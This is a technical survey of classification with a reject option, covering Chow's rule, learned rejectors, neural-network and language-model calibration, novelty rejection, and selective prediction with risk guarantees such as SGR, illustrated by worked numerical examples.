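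E(R) = e_min + (e₀ − e_min) exp(−R/r₀)

Here e₀ is the error rate without rejection, e_min is the floor that the curve approaches, and r₀ determines how fast it approaches. For a system from the German company AEG, the fitted values are 0.0347, 0.0011 and 0.0525, respectively. Out of 10,000 digits, this system would make 347 errors without rejection, 141 after rejecting 500 digits, 61 after rejecting 1,000 and 30 after rejecting 1,500. The first 500 rejections prevent 206 errors, while the third 500 prevent only 31.

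The system from the American company OCR Systems made the fewest errors before rejection. It misread about 1.6 percent of the digits, less than half as many as AEG's system, but rejection lowered its error rate much less because its confidence scores did little to distinguish errors from correct readings. The two systems' fitted error curves cross at a reject rate of about 5 percent. At a reject rate of 10 percent, AEG's system has an error rate of 0.6 percent and OCR Systems' has an error rate of about 1.3 percent, so the better choice depends on how many rejections the clerks can handle.

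Geist and Wilkinson compared the curves with perfect rejection, in which every rejected answer is wrong until no errors remain. All but three of the systems started with 53 to 74 percent of the slope that perfect rejection would give, then became less effective as fewer errors remained. Geist and Wilkinson called this process inherently inefficient. But perfect rejection is a stricter standard than Chow's optimum. If a character is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, no machine can determine whether its answer is wrong, and rejecting such characters gives up a correct answer for every error it prevents.

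A steep start can even be a sign of poor classification. In most of the fits, more than half of the first rejected answers were wrong. On characters with only two plausible readings, a machine with the true posteriors would be wrong at most half the time, because it would choose the more likely reading. One entrant deliberately submitted an illegal character for 90 percent of the answers it rejected. These added errors made its rejections look unusually efficient.

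The curves had much the same shape even though the systems used very different algorithms. Wilkinson and colleagues thought this might mean that the curves were about as good as the test data allowed, but their theoretical analysis suggested considerable room for improvement. They left this paradox for further research. A small experiment supports the theoretical analysis. Geist read the first 10,000 test digits, marked 1.22 percent of them as ambiguous and misread 0.35 percent of the rest. At the same reject rate, even the best machine had a selective risk more than four times as high. Geist was only one reader and read only part of the test, but a gap this large suggests that many of the characters that the machines classified with low confidence were not ambiguous to a person.

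## When the class probabilities have to be learned

Chow's proofs assume that the designer knows the true posterior probabilities and that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. A classifier that learns from labeled examples violates both assumptions, and the two violations need different remedies. It has only estimates of the posteriors, and it will eventually receive an input that belongs to none of the classes.

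### The plug-in rule

The simplest approach is to treat the estimates as the true values. This plug-in rule picks the class with the largest estimated posterior if that estimate is at least 1 − c, and otherwise rejects. With two classes, let η(x) be the true posterior of the first class and η̂(x) its estimate. The rule picks the first class if η̂(x) is at least 1 − c and the second if η̂(x) is at most c.

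Chow's rule doesn't need exact posteriors, because an estimation error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across c or 1 − c. Even then, the error adds little to the expected loss when the true posterior is close to the threshold.

The excess risk of a rule is its expected cost minus that of Chow's rule with the true posteriors. Suppose the estimates are never off by more than a small amount ε. The plug-in rule can then differ from Chow's only on inputs whose posterior is within ε of c or 1 − c, and each difference costs at most ε. Therefore

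excess risk ≤ ε × (share of inputs with η(x) within ε of c or 1 − c).

In the normal example from the previous section, with means two standard deviations apart and c = 0.2, about 15 percent of inputs have a posterior within 0.05 of a threshold. A rule that uses estimates accurate to within 0.05 therefore has an excess risk of at most 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, only the 3 percent of inputs within 0.01 of a threshold matter, and the bound falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0003.

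Herbei and Wegkamp worked out the general result in 2006. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) summarizes their finding that the speed at which a plug-in rule approaches the optimum depends on how well η̂ estimates η and on how η behaves near c and 1 − c. A margin condition describes that behavior by requiring that the share of inputs with η within t of either threshold be at most A tᵅ, for some constant A and every t > 0. The limit above then becomes 2A ε¹⁺ᵅ, so the same estimates do less harm when α is larger. The normal example has α = 1. In Chow's uniform example, the top posterior is either 2/3 or 1, so with c = 0.2 no input comes within 0.13 of a threshold, and estimates off by less than that reproduce Chow's rule exactly.

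A small excess risk can accompany a large change in the error rate. Suppose an overconfident classifier in the normal example squares the odds, estimating 16 to 1 when the true odds are 4 to 1. With c = 0.2, it rejects 16.8 percent of inputs instead of 33.4 percent, and its error rate is 8.9 percent instead of 4.5 percent. The risk rises only from 0.112 to 0.123, because the additional answers are mostly correct, but a designer who promised customers an error rate below 5 percent would break that promise. Here the estimates still rank the inputs in the right order, so raising the required confidence from 0.8 to 16/17, or about 0.94, restores Chow's rule.

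### A separate threshold for each class

Moving one threshold is not enough if the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another. Suppose a digit reader's estimate is 0.1 too high when it picks "4" and 0.1 too low when it picks "9", and c is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.85, the reader accepts 4s whose true posterior is as low as 0.75 and rejects 9s whose true posterior is as high as 0.94. A higher threshold would wrongly reject more 9s, and a lower one would wrongly accept more 4s. Requiring an estimate of 0.95 for a 4 and 0.75 for a 9 corrects both errors.

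Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) proposed such class-specific thresholds in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They argued that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain significant estimation errors. They showed that, for any reject rate, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. This guarantee is weak, because a designer can always set all the thresholds to the same value. The example with the 4s and 9s shows when class-specific thresholds are more accurate.

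This is consistent with Chow's proof, which concerns thresholds on the true posteriors. A threshold on wrong estimates is one of the rival rules that the proof covers, and Chow's exchange argument shows how to improve it. The reader should reject 4s with a true posterior of 0.8 and answer an equal number of 9s with a true posterior of 0.9 instead. The two class-specific thresholds make this exchange, so they apply Chow's rule to the true posteriors. This works only because the estimates rank the inputs correctly within each class. If two smudges both get an estimate of 0.9 for "4" but have true posteriors of 0.95 and 0.6, no threshold on the estimate can separate them.

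To find the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start with values so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step, their program tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, within the permitted reject rate. This search may miss the best combination of thresholds. They tested the method on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, assigning each pixel to one of five classes, such as sugar beets, carrots or bare soil. They trained a nearest-neighbor classifier and a small neural network on 5,124 pixels and tested them on another 5,820. With both classifiers, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at reject rates of up to 20 percent.

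However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the chance features of a sample more closely than one can, so some of the advantage might disappear on new images.

*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by choosing a neural network's class-specific thresholds on separate validation data. The method needs no rejection cost. It chooses the thresholds that give the highest accuracy on the answered inputs, provided that the network would have been right on no more than about half of the rejected ones. In an artificial problem with four overlapping classes, this raised accuracy on the answered inputs from 71.4 to 83 percent. In another, with two classes, the thresholds met the condition on the validation data, but the network would have been right on 61.5 percent of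 the inputs they later rejected. A designer whose rejection cost is 0.1 would also need to reject many more inputs than the condition allows, because at that cost it is worth rejecting even inputs that the classifier has an 85 percent chance of getting right.

### Learning the rejection decision directly

Because the decision to reject depends only on which side of the threshold the largest posterior falls, a designer can also train a classifier to make that decision without estimating the posteriors accurately everywhere. The aim is to minimize the average loss on the training examples, where an error counts as 1 and a rejection as c. Minimizing this loss directly is hard because it jumps between 0, c and 1 for each example, and a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves the average unchanged. Training methods therefore minimize a smoother replacement, called a surrogate loss.

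Bartlett and Wegkamp designed a surrogate loss for two classes. Their classifier computes a score f(x), names the first class if the score is above ½ and the second if it is below −½, and rejects in between. Let z equal f(x) when the true class is the first and −f(x) when it is the second, so that a positive z means the score points toward the right class. The loss is

- 1 − z(1 − c)/c if z < 0;
- 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1;
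- 0 if z ≥ 1.

For c = 0.2, the loss is 0 for a score of 1 in the right direction, 1 for a score of 0, and 5 for a score of 1 in the wrong direction. On any given input, the expected loss consists of straight segments that meet at scores of −1, 0 and 1, so one of these three scores always minimizes it:

| Score | Expected surrogate loss | The same multiplied by c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − η)/c | 1 − η | First class |
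| 0 | 1 | c | Reject |
| −1 | η/c | η | Second class |

The third column contains the expected costs in Chow's problem, so minimizing the surrogate loss gives the same decisions as Chow's rule, even though the best score takes only three values and carries no further information about the posterior. A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it gives the same decisions as Chow's rule when the data are unlimited and the choice of functions is unrestricted.

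Bartlett and Wegkamp also proved that a classifier's excess risk is at most 2c times the amount by which its surrogate loss exceeds the minimum, so a classifier that nearly minimizes the surrogate loss has nearly the lowest real cost. The margin condition helps here too. When the program chooses from a finite list of functions, the part of the excess loss due to having only n training examples shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)), which is n^(−1/2) when α = 0 and n^(−2/3) when α = 1.

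*Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) takes an intermediate approach, using a loss that estimates the posterior only near Chow's two thresholds.

These guarantees assume that the program can choose any function, or at least a nearly optimal one. In practice, designers restrict the choice, for example to linear functions, and the score can then be a poor guide to where the classifier fails. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that must split a single measurement at one cutoff. To put numbers on the example, suppose that measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Those above 6 are always positive, those between 3 and 6 are always negative, and those below 3 are positive half the time. The best cutoff is 6, which gives an error rate of 15 percent, all from measurements below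 3.

If the designer uses distance from the cutoff as a measure of confidence, the classifier first rejects measurements near 6, where it is always right, while all its errors lie at least 3 units from the cutoff. With c = 0.2, no threshold on this distance lowers the cost below 0.15. Moving the cutoff to 3 and rejecting everything within 3 units of it lowers the cost to 0.12, but also rejects all the easy negatives. A separate function that rejects only measurements below 3 lowers the cost to 0.06. Chow's rule would make the same rejections if it had the true posteriors, so the problem is the restricted classifier's score.

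Cortes and colleagues therefore train two functions together, a classifier and a rejector that determines whether the system uses the classifier's answer. The two can come from different families, so a simple classifier can have a more flexible rejector. Their surrogate losses are Bayes-consistent, but the guarantee weakens as the rejection cost c approaches ½. The excess risk is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by (1 − c)(1 − 2c), which is about 2 times the excess surrogate loss when c is 0.2 and about 18 times when c is 0.45.

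Cortes and colleagues compared the separate rejector with a confidence threshold, trained with a hinge loss of Bartlett and Wegkamp's type, on seven small data sets. At c = 0.25, the separate rejector had a significantly lower cost on five of them. On the data set "skin", its average cost was 0.043, compared with 0.158 for the confidence threshold. When the confidence threshold was adjusted to reject 5.2 percent of inputs, as the separate rejector did, its error rate was 13.5 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the separate rejector. On data about liver disorders, however, the separate rejector rejected 98 percent of inputs and had a cost of 0.248, close to the 0.25 cost of rejecting everything.

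Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the theory behind separate rejectors covers only two classes and a few losses. Their own method trains a binary classifier for each class to determine whether that class's posterior is above 1 − c, using different costs for the two kinds of mistake. When c is 0.2, wrongly accepting a class costs 0.8 and wrongly turning it down costs 0.2. If the class has posterior p, the expected cost is 0.8(1 − p) for accepting it and 0.2p for turning it down, so accepting is better when p is above 0.8.

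The system answers if exactly one binary classifier accepts its class, and rejects if none or several do. Several sometimes accept because the classifiers are imperfectly trained, even though two classes cannot both have posteriors above 0.8. The method works with any loss suitable for ordinary two-class problems, including some that cannot be used to estimate posteriors. One of these, the sigmoid loss, is robust to mislabeled examples. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the training labels, it gave the lowest combined penalty for errors and rejections in most tests, while some competing methods did worse than rejecting everything.

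All of these methods build the rejection cost into training, so changing the cost requires retraining. With good posterior estimates, the designer can move the threshold instead.

### How well calibrated neural networks are

Many systems still apply a threshold to a network's confidence score, which works as intended if the scores are calibrated. Calibration is a weaker requirement than having the true posteriors. A program that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, when the scores are calibrated, answering only at a confidence of 1 − c or more gives the lowest expected loss that any rule could achieve from those scores alone. Chow's proof applies, with the score in place of the input.

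Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A value of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that binning tends to make this figure too low.

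In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than earlier ones. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. With two classes and T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so it exactly corrects a classifier that reports the square of the true odds.

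*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. For example, ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8 percent correctly with a calibration error of 0.038. Under Chow's rule, underconfidence causes unnecessary rejections rather than extra errors. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

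Specialized networks can still be overconfident. *MUSE* (2026) reports that its network for sensing with millimeter-wave radio signals was overconfident on all four data sets. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by 45 to 70 percent, but this correction does not always lead to useful rejections. In multiclass tests by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, a standard network had almost the same cost at every value of c, even after temperature scaling, because it remained too confident to reject ambiguous inputs.

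A language model can also state its confidence as a number when asked. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was close enough. In the hardest version, they stated an average of 34.2 percent when the actual probability was 9.6 percent. If 90 percent confidence corresponds to different accuracy on hard and easy tests, a single threshold won't suit both, which is the same problem as with the 4s and 9s but across tasks instead of classes.

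Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, so moving a threshold within that gap would change few decisions. The score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, which is one reason to look at the distribution of a model's confidence too.

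Average calibration error can also be a poor guide to which model is safest to use with a threshold. *TSNBench* (2026) tested 16 language models on questions about time-sensitive computer networks. OpenAI's o3 had the highest calibration error, at 0.195, yet it rarely gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A high threshold would therefore reject most of its wrong answers, although it might also reject many correct ones. The decision to accept an answer depends only on which side of the threshold its confidence falls, so the designer needs to know how accurate the answers are near and above 1 − c.

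### Inputs that belong to no class

Better calibration on ordinary inputs does not help a classifier reject unusual ones. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the first centered at −1 and the second at +1, and the classifier receives a measurement of 10. The odds in favor of the second class at a measurement x are e²ˣ, which is about 485 million to one at x = 10. The posterior probability of the second class is therefore within about two parts in a billion of certainty. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers at any practical rejection cost, even though fewer than one in a billion billion members of the second class would have a measurement that high.

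As with the stain that a digit reader takes for an 8, the answer depends only on how probable the input is under one class relative to the other, no matter how improbable it is under both. "Second class" would be the right answer if the assumptions were true, but a broken sensor or an unlisted class is a much more likely explanation than such an extreme member of either class.

According to Hendrickx and colleagues, such novelty can arise because the training data does not cover every situation, an attacker constructs an input to mislead the classifier, or conditions drift after training. More training data can help if it covers the new situations. Ambiguity often remains no matter how many examples the designer collects, because either the measurements do not determine the class or the chosen type of model cannot represent the true boundary.

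Distance-based rejection withholds an answer when an input is too far from the known examples. In the normal example, a limit of four standard deviations from the nearer mean would reject every measurement above 5 or below −5, including about 3 in every 100,000 genuine inputs. Other versions estimate the overall density of the inputs and reject where it is too low. None of these rules replaces Chow's. A measurement of 0 is only one standard deviation from each mean, so the distance rule accepts it, even though the two classes are equally probable.

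A system can apply both tests in sequence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the classifier and can be added to any classifier. It usually detects only novelty, because it does not use the classifier's output. A dependent rejector uses that output, so it can detect ambiguity. With a distance limit of four standard deviations and c = 0.2, the combined system answers only when the measurement is between 0.69 and 5 on either side of zero.

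Chow's rule can also handle both kinds of input on its own if the designer adds a class for everything else. Suppose one input in a million is a foreign object whose measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50. At 10, the foreign class is about 19 billion times as probable as the other two together. With c = 0.2, the classifier assigns no inputs to the two original classes beyond about 6.6 in either direction, and it still rejects the ambiguous inputs in the middle. If foreign objects were a thousand times rarer, this limit would move only to about 7.7, because normal densities fall quickly. The more doubtful assumption is that the original classes remain normal that far from their means, where the designer has no examples to check.

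Inputs may also change gradually while still belonging to a listed class. Hekler and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet photographs with added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Calibration methods fitted to clean images still helped under mild corruption, but under severe corruption they could make calibration worse than no correction. For the EVA network, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. This is probably because corruption reduces accuracy more than confidence. Before correction, EVA was underconfident, so its accuracy could fall somewhat without making it overconfident, and temperature scaling removed that margin. A threshold chosen on clean images can therefore allow many more errors than expected on corrupted ones.

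Calibration findings from photographs may not apply to medical images. ConvNeXt and another convolutional network were better calibrated than the transformers on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, although ConvNeXt had been worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer on ImageNet. Calibration methods also helped less on three of the four medical data sets.

### Rejection as a ratio of densities

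*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) bases rejection on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about the input and that it is wrong. The best test compares how likely the input is under each, and rejects the input when the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is too low. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is proportional to the odds that the answer is correct, so with exact probabilities the test is Chow's rule again. The paper's practical contribution is new ways to estimate the ratio. In its experiments, these consistently outperformed existing methods when the test inputs had a different distribution from the training inputs.

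*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) compares the real inputs with an idealized distribution, on which a given classifier would do better. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, explains and extends the idea. Let P be the real distribution of inputs and ℓ(x) the classifier's expected loss on input x. The idealized distribution Q is the one that minimizes

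average of ℓ(x) under Q + λ × KL(Q ‖ P).

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It keeps Q from concentrating entirely on the easiest inputs, and a larger λ keeps Q closer to P. The solution reweights every input by the density ratio

ρ(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system rejects inputs whose ratio is below a threshold.

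Suppose half of the inputs have an error probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.4. With λ = 0.2, the ratios are about 1.70 and 0.30, so the easy inputs make up 85 percent of the idealized distribution. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 on the ratio, so the system rejects the hard half. The ratio falls as the expected loss rises, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the classifier names the most probable class, this threshold rule is exactly Chow's rule.

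Soen also considers an idealized joint distribution over inputs and labels. With suitably matched thresholds, this version rejects only inputs that the first version also rejects, and generally fewer of them. When the loss simply counts errors, it still ranks inputs by their probability of error, so it amounts to Chow's rule with a higher rejection cost. The ranking can differ for losses that also depend on the probability the classifier gave the true class. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) extends the framework to systems that pass inputs to an expert.

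The density ratio in Soen's account depends only on the expected loss, because an input's rarity affects P and Q equally and cancels out. Despite its name, the ratio therefore does not detect novelty. Under the two-class model, the measurement of 10 has an expected loss of almost zero, so it gets nearly the highest possible ratio, and the system answers it.

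## Selective prediction when no rejection cost is given

Chow's rule and the learned versions of it need a rejection cost c, which often nobody can specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that can disengage, where it is hard to say how many needless disengagements would be as bad as one driving error. The designer may still know what error rate is acceptable, or how many rejected cases the staff can handle, and can then fix that quantity and optimize the other.

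### Limits on risk or on coverage

This gives two problems:

- given a limit λ on the selective risk, answer as many inputs as possible;
- given a minimum coverage, make the selective risk as low as possible.

Pietraszek formulated the first problem in 2005, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* added the second. The paper proves that both have the same kind of solution as Chow's problem. Let r(x) be the expected loss of the classifier's answer on input x, which is 1 − m(x) for the most probable class when every error costs 1. The best rejector answers if r(x) is below a threshold, rejects if it is above, and answers with some fixed probability if it equals the threshold. This holds for any already trained classifier, although the Bayes classifier gives the best result overall.

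The selective risk is at most λ exactly when r(x) − λ averages zero or less over the answered inputs. Answering inputs with r(x) below λ therefore makes room to answer some with r(x) above λ. The designer can answer the most inputs by starting with the smallest r(x) and continuing until answering more would push the selective risk above λ.

The threshold is therefore usually higher than λ. In the earlier normal example, with means two standard deviations apart, limiting the selective risk to 5 percent gives a threshold of about 0.14, and the machine answers about 57 percent of inputs. If the designer instead required each answer to have at most a 5 percent probability of error, the machine would answer only 32.5 percent of inputs, with a selective risk of 2.1 percent.

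Chow's uniform example shows why the machine may need to randomize. In it, 3/8 of inputs are ambiguous, with an error probability of 1/3, and the machine is certain about the rest. With λ = 0.1, answering the certain inputs leaves an allowance of 5/8 × 0.1 = 0.0625 for errors above the rate λ on the ambiguous ones. Answering all the ambiguous inputs would use 3/8 × (1/3 − 0.1) = 0.0875, so the machine can answer only a random 5/7 of them. This gives a coverage of 89 percent and a selective risk of exactly 10 percent. When the measurements are continuous, inputs exactly at the threshold are usually too rare for randomization to matter.

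The three problems do differ in practice, because a known cost fixes the threshold at c whatever other inputs the machine receives, while a limit on selective risk makes the threshold depend on the mix of inputs. If ambiguous inputs fell from 37.5 to 30 percent of the total in the uniform example, the machine would answer all of them, even though none had become easier to read.

The solution uses r(x) only to rank inputs, so the designer doesn't need its exact values. Any score that puts inputs in the same order will work, and the paper calls this a proper uncertainty score. For example, the overconfident classifier that squares the odds still provides one. If the classifier's own confidence ranks inputs badly, the designer can train a second model to predict the loss on each input and use that prediction as the score.

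### Risk-coverage curves

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies which combinations of selective risk and coverage a learner can reach from m training examples. It calls a combination achievable if some learning algorithm attains at least that coverage and at most that risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The best achievable combinations form a curve that runs from a classifier that answers everything, as in ordinary learning, to one that never makes an error.

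In practice, researchers estimate the curve for one classifier and one uncertainty score. They sort labeled test examples from least to most uncertain and calculate the error rate on the first example, the first two, the first three and so on. The average of these rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AuRC. Suppose a classifier gets one of four examples wrong. If the wrong answer is the most uncertain, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AuRC is 0.06. If it is the least uncertain, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AuRC is 0.52.

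The AuRC estimates the selective risk at a coverage chosen at random, so it gives full weight to coverages that the designer would never use. When two systems' curves cross, as those of AEG and OCR Systems did in the census test, the system with the lower area can have the higher risk at the coverage the designer needs.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe another measure, from a 2017 paper by Condessa and colleagues, which counts the inputs that the system either answers correctly or rejects when its answer would have been wrong. Rejecting an input improves the expected count only if the answer is more likely wrong than right, so the measure implicitly sets the rejection cost at 1/2. On a two-class problem, a classifier with the true posteriors could therefore never improve its expected score by rejecting.

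A designer can also train an uncertainty score to make the AuRC small, but the sorting step makes direct training hard. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* replaces the AuRC with an average over all pairs of examples, where each pair contributes the loss on its first example if the score ranks that example as no more uncertain than the second. If no two scores are equal, this average is never larger than the AuRC. In the example with one wrong answer out of four, both are 0.06 if that answer is the most uncertain. If it is the least uncertain, the pairwise average is 0.25 and the AuRC is 0.52. The paper trains the score on a smooth version of the pairwise average. In its experiments, the resulting scores consistently outperformed common baselines and did about as well as the best methods designed for particular models.

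### When a learner can avoid all errors

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the zero-error end of the curve, assuming that a fixed rule determines the class of every input and that the designer's candidate rules include the true one. Every true posterior is then 0 or 1, so Chow's rule would classify every input. The learner rejects inputs only because the training data don't yet determine which rule is true.

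Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that classifies all the training examples correctly. It answers where the remaining rules agree and rejects where they disagree. Suppose the true rule is a cutoff on one measurement, with the highest negative example at 4.1 and the lowest positive one at 4.6. Every cutoff between these values fits the examples, so the learner rejects measurements in that gap and answers all others without error. No strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs, because when two remaining rules disagree on an input, either could be the true one.

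With N candidate rules, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 100 rules, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the learner answers at least 92.6 percent of inputs. In the proof, a group of rules that disagree with one another on at least a share q of inputs can all remain only if every training example falls outside that share, which has a probability of at most (1 − q)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᴺ such groups, which gives the term N ln 2. The corresponding term for a learner that answers everything is only ln N, so in this example its error rate would be at most about 0.9 percent. Eliminating those errors may require rejecting several times as many inputs.

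With infinitely many candidate rules, the coverage can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the classes. However many training points the learner has, a line can separate any new point from the training points on its arc, so the lines that fit the training data disagree everywhere except at the training points. This arrangement is extreme, and linear classifiers do have guaranteed coverage when the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions. The learner can apply the strategy without listing the lines. It adds the new input to the training set, first with one label and then with the other, and rejects the input if a line can separate the classes both times.

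Real labels are noisy, so no learner can rule out errors in this way. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aim only to match the best candidate rule on the inputs the learner answers. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs the learner must reject to do this shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. The exact method is computationally hard, so they approximated it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the idea as retraining the model while forcing it to label the input differently. If the model still fits the training data almost as well, the data provide little information about that input, and the system should reject it.

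### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a trained network and m labeled examples not used to train it. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the error limit on these examples is unsafe, because the observed error rate may be below the true one by chance. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), accounts for this. The designer chooses a target for the selective risk and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it.

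1. Sort the held-out examples by the network's confidence and use the confidence of the middle example as the first threshold.
2. Count the n examples that the network would answer at this threshold, and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ′, by solving Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains.
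5. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound b.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps. Setting δ′ to δ/13 keeps the probability that any of the 13 bounds is wrong below δ. For δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 1 percent, the network must answer at least 943 of the held-out examples, even if it makes no errors on them. The method works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks inputs badly leads to low coverage.

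Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on ImageNet with two networks, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it. They set δ to 0.001 and measured confidence by the network's largest estimated class probability (the top softmax score).

| Target selective risk | VGG-16: coverage | VGG-16: test error | ResNet-50: coverage | ResNet-50: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
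| 2% | 23.2% | 1.3% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 4.5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 9.5% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 86.8% | 19.6% |

ResNet-50 met a 2 percent error target with 59 percent coverage on an easier version of the task, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. These figures now mainly show how much the results depend on the underlying classifier. On the standard task, ResNet-50 had to reject 23 percent of the images to bring its error rate down to 14.8 percent, while ConvNeXt, in tests by Hekler and colleagues, had an error rate of 13.8 percent without rejecting any.

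The test errors were all below their targets, but the guarantees appear weaker than the stated 99.9 percent. In the ResNet-50 experiment with five guesses, the threshold for the 2 percent target gave about 269 errors in 14,800 answers on the held-out images. A network with a true error rate of 2 percent would make 269 or fewer errors about one time in 20. At the stated confidence, the formula in step 3 gives a bound of about 2.3 percent, which is above the target.

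The proof also treats the thresholds as fixed, although the search chooses each one after counting the errors at the previous one. Later methods avoid this problem. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, fixes all its candidate thresholds before using any calibration labels. The bounds for all candidates then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95 percent, so the designer can choose the candidate with the highest coverage.

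*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar guarantee and offers the alternative of choosing the threshold on one labeled set and computing its bound on another, so that the second set has to support only one bound. With δ = 0.05 and 100 candidates, certifying a 1 percent risk takes at least 757 error-free answers if the designer splits δ equally among the candidates, but only 299 if the designer has already chosen one. However, the first set needs labels too. A third approach is to test the thresholds one after another in a fixed order. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) compares this approach with two others.

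SGR is still in use, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. SGR certifies only the selective risk, but *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to the probability of answering and the system's overall usefulness. All these guarantees require future inputs to come from the same population as the held-out examples.

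### Networks with a built-in rejector

SGR adds a rejector to a network already trained to classify every input. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead trains the two together. Its network has a shared main part, one output that classifies and another that decides whether to answer. Training aims for low selective risk at a coverage the designer chooses in advance, so the network can concentrate on the inputs it will answer. In their experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a consistently better tradeoff between risk and coverage than earlier methods achieved, most of which put a threshold on a trained network's confidence.

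For a fixed classifier, no rejector can do better than a threshold on r(x). Joint training can therefore help only by making the classifier more accurate on the inputs it answers or by producing an output that ranks inputs better than the softmax score does. Separating these two effects requires applying a softmax threshold to SelectiveNet's own classifier, because comparing SelectiveNet with an ordinary network measures them together. If the threshold worked as well as the built-in rejector, the benefit would come from the training and the extra output would be unnecessary.

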